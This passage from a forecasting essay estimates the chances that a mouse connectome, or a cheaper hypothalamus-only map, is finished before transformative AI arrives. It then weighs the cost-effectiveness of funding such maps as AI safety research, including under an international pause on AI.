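| A map of the hypothalamus replaces the whole-brain map | 11 / 73 / 98% | 14% | 65% | 15% |
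| Transformative AI arrives five years later | 4 / 42 / 81% | 19% | 64% | 19% (AI by 2055) |
| The goal is a faithful mouse emulation | 0 / 10 / 39% | 4% | 33% | 3% |

**Funding.** More funding makes a limited difference. If it cut the remaining time by 30 percent, the middle date for M would move from 2037 to 2034, which is still after most of the dates in the short distribution. The early date of 2031 already assumed a well-funded project.

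Cutting the lag to one year helps about as much as speeding up the map. It would probably cost much less, because it mostly takes preparation that could start now, but it would also require a developer who is ready to use the result.

According to the hypothalamus row, if somebody pays for the project soon, the map has a 10 percent chance of being ready by early 2030, 50 percent by the end of 2032 and 90 percent by the middle of 2038. Mapping one part of the brain is the only change to the mapping itself that brings the 50 percent date close to the early AI forecasts. But a partial map might cut off the axons that matter, so a finding that arrived in time might be less complete.

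Combining the partial map with a one-year lag raises the weighted figure to 22 percent, more than any single change in the table does. The chance under the short distribution is still only 21 percent, because half of that distribution falls before 2029.

Delaying transformative AI by five years more than doubles the weighted chance that the map comes first. Having five more years to correct the first systems would have the same effect, because it would move the deadline by the same amount. The AI Futures Project, which wants a pause, published a proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. If an international agreement held off transformative AI until the end of 2040, the map would have about a 42 percent chance of arriving in time.

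A pause of uncertain length is also the situation in which early preparation matters most. Suppose a pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, the map needs T months from the start of the pause, and earlier work would reduce that by Δ months. The earlier work makes the difference only if the pause collapses in the gap between the two finishing dates. The chance of that is

e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT).

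For a small Δ, this is largest when h is 1/T, and it is then about Δ / (eT), where e is about 2.72. If the map needs five years and earlier work saves one of them, the formula gives up to about 8 percentage points. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses the same reasoning for human emulation and gets less than 1 point, because it estimates that $100 million spent beforehand would shorten a year of work by only about a week and a half. Early work helps a mouse map more because the slowest parts are physical, so a project can finish them in advance.

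The 3 percent estimate is for a mouse, and a human emulation would come later. Schons gives an optimistic date of the late 2040s for the first human emulation, assuming that researchers first succeed with much smaller brains, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doesn't expect the first one to copy a particular person, though most of the safety arguments for emulation depend on knowing whose mind is being emulated.

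### Whether a small chance justifies the cost

A 9 percent chance of being in time would be worth a lot if the finding could prevent a catastrophe, but a funder adds only part of that chance, because some of it would exist anyway. In the table, early funding for a whole map raises the weighted chance by about 3 percentage points, and an early map of the hypothalamus raises it by about 6.

What those points are worth depends on two further numbers that nobody knows. One is the chance that a finding which arrives in time turns out to be useful, and the other is how much a useful finding would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose the first is 5 percent and the second is 5 percentage points. Then:

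- Early funding for a whole map reduces the risk by 0.03 × 0.05 × 5, or 0.0075 percentage points. At a cost of $1.5 billion, that is 0.005 points per billion dollars.
- A map of the hypothalamus reduces it by 0.015 points for about $35 million, which is equivalent to roughly 0.4 points per billion.

For comparison, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would yield 0.003 points per billion, and concludes that it is probably not worth making. It estimates a rate five times higher for the first $10 million, which it says might be worth investing. On these guesses, the rate for a whole map paid for entirely as safety research falls between those two, and the rate for the hypothalamus map is far above both.

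The absolute figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison between the two maps is more reliable, because the same guesses apply to both. The $35 million excludes the experiments that would follow, and a partial map is less likely to contain the whole answer. But the partial map would still be the better choice even if it were only a tenth as useful.

The best argument against spending safety money on a whole map is that other research can help sooner. Researchers can already test oversight methods or study the insides of language models, and developers can use the results within months. Money for connectomics takes years to have any effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that pre-AGI spending on emulation will achieve essentially nothing if AGI is less than five years away. Connectomics is a larger field with more mature methods, but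 its labs would also need time to hire people and build microscopes. Schons began working on brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but he is now less sure that emulation will reduce them, given how fast AI is moving.

Spending on brain research could also do harm by speeding up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That seems too small to determine whether the research should be funded, although an average would not show the small chance of a discovery that greatly helped AI companies.

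However, the map is most likely to arrive in time in the futures where it would be most useful. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, language models have probably stalled or governments have slowed them down. If they have stalled, developers may have turned to brain-like systems, which need reward functions of the kind Byrnes wants to copy. If governments have slowed them down, people would have time to use what they learned from the map. The 5 percent chance that the map would be useful may therefore be too low for those futures, even if it is too high for AI in general.

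Much of the money would also come from budgets that don't pay for AI safety. In their proposal for IFP, Marblestone and Payne would use general science funding, and they argue that the maps would also help with psychiatric conditions such as major depression, which researchers increasingly see as disorders of long-range wiring. If a government or a medical charity would pay for a mouse connectome on those grounds anyway, safety funders could pay only for what a medical project might leave out, such as neuropeptide labels in the hypothalamus or the preparation that shortens L.

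A funder also doesn't have to commit the whole sum at the start. Under IFP's plan, the project would release a pilot map of about 10 cubic millimetres in its first year, when it would have received $30 million of its $150 million. If the barcodes failed at that size, Congress could stop funding the project.

For someone concerned only with AI safety, the hypothalamus map and preparing to use it look like reasonable bets at a few tens of millions of dollars, but a billion-dollar whole-brain map does not. The case for the whole-brain map would be much stronger if governments agreed to slow AI down, or if barcoding brought the price close to the $30 million per brain that Marblestone and Payne expect.
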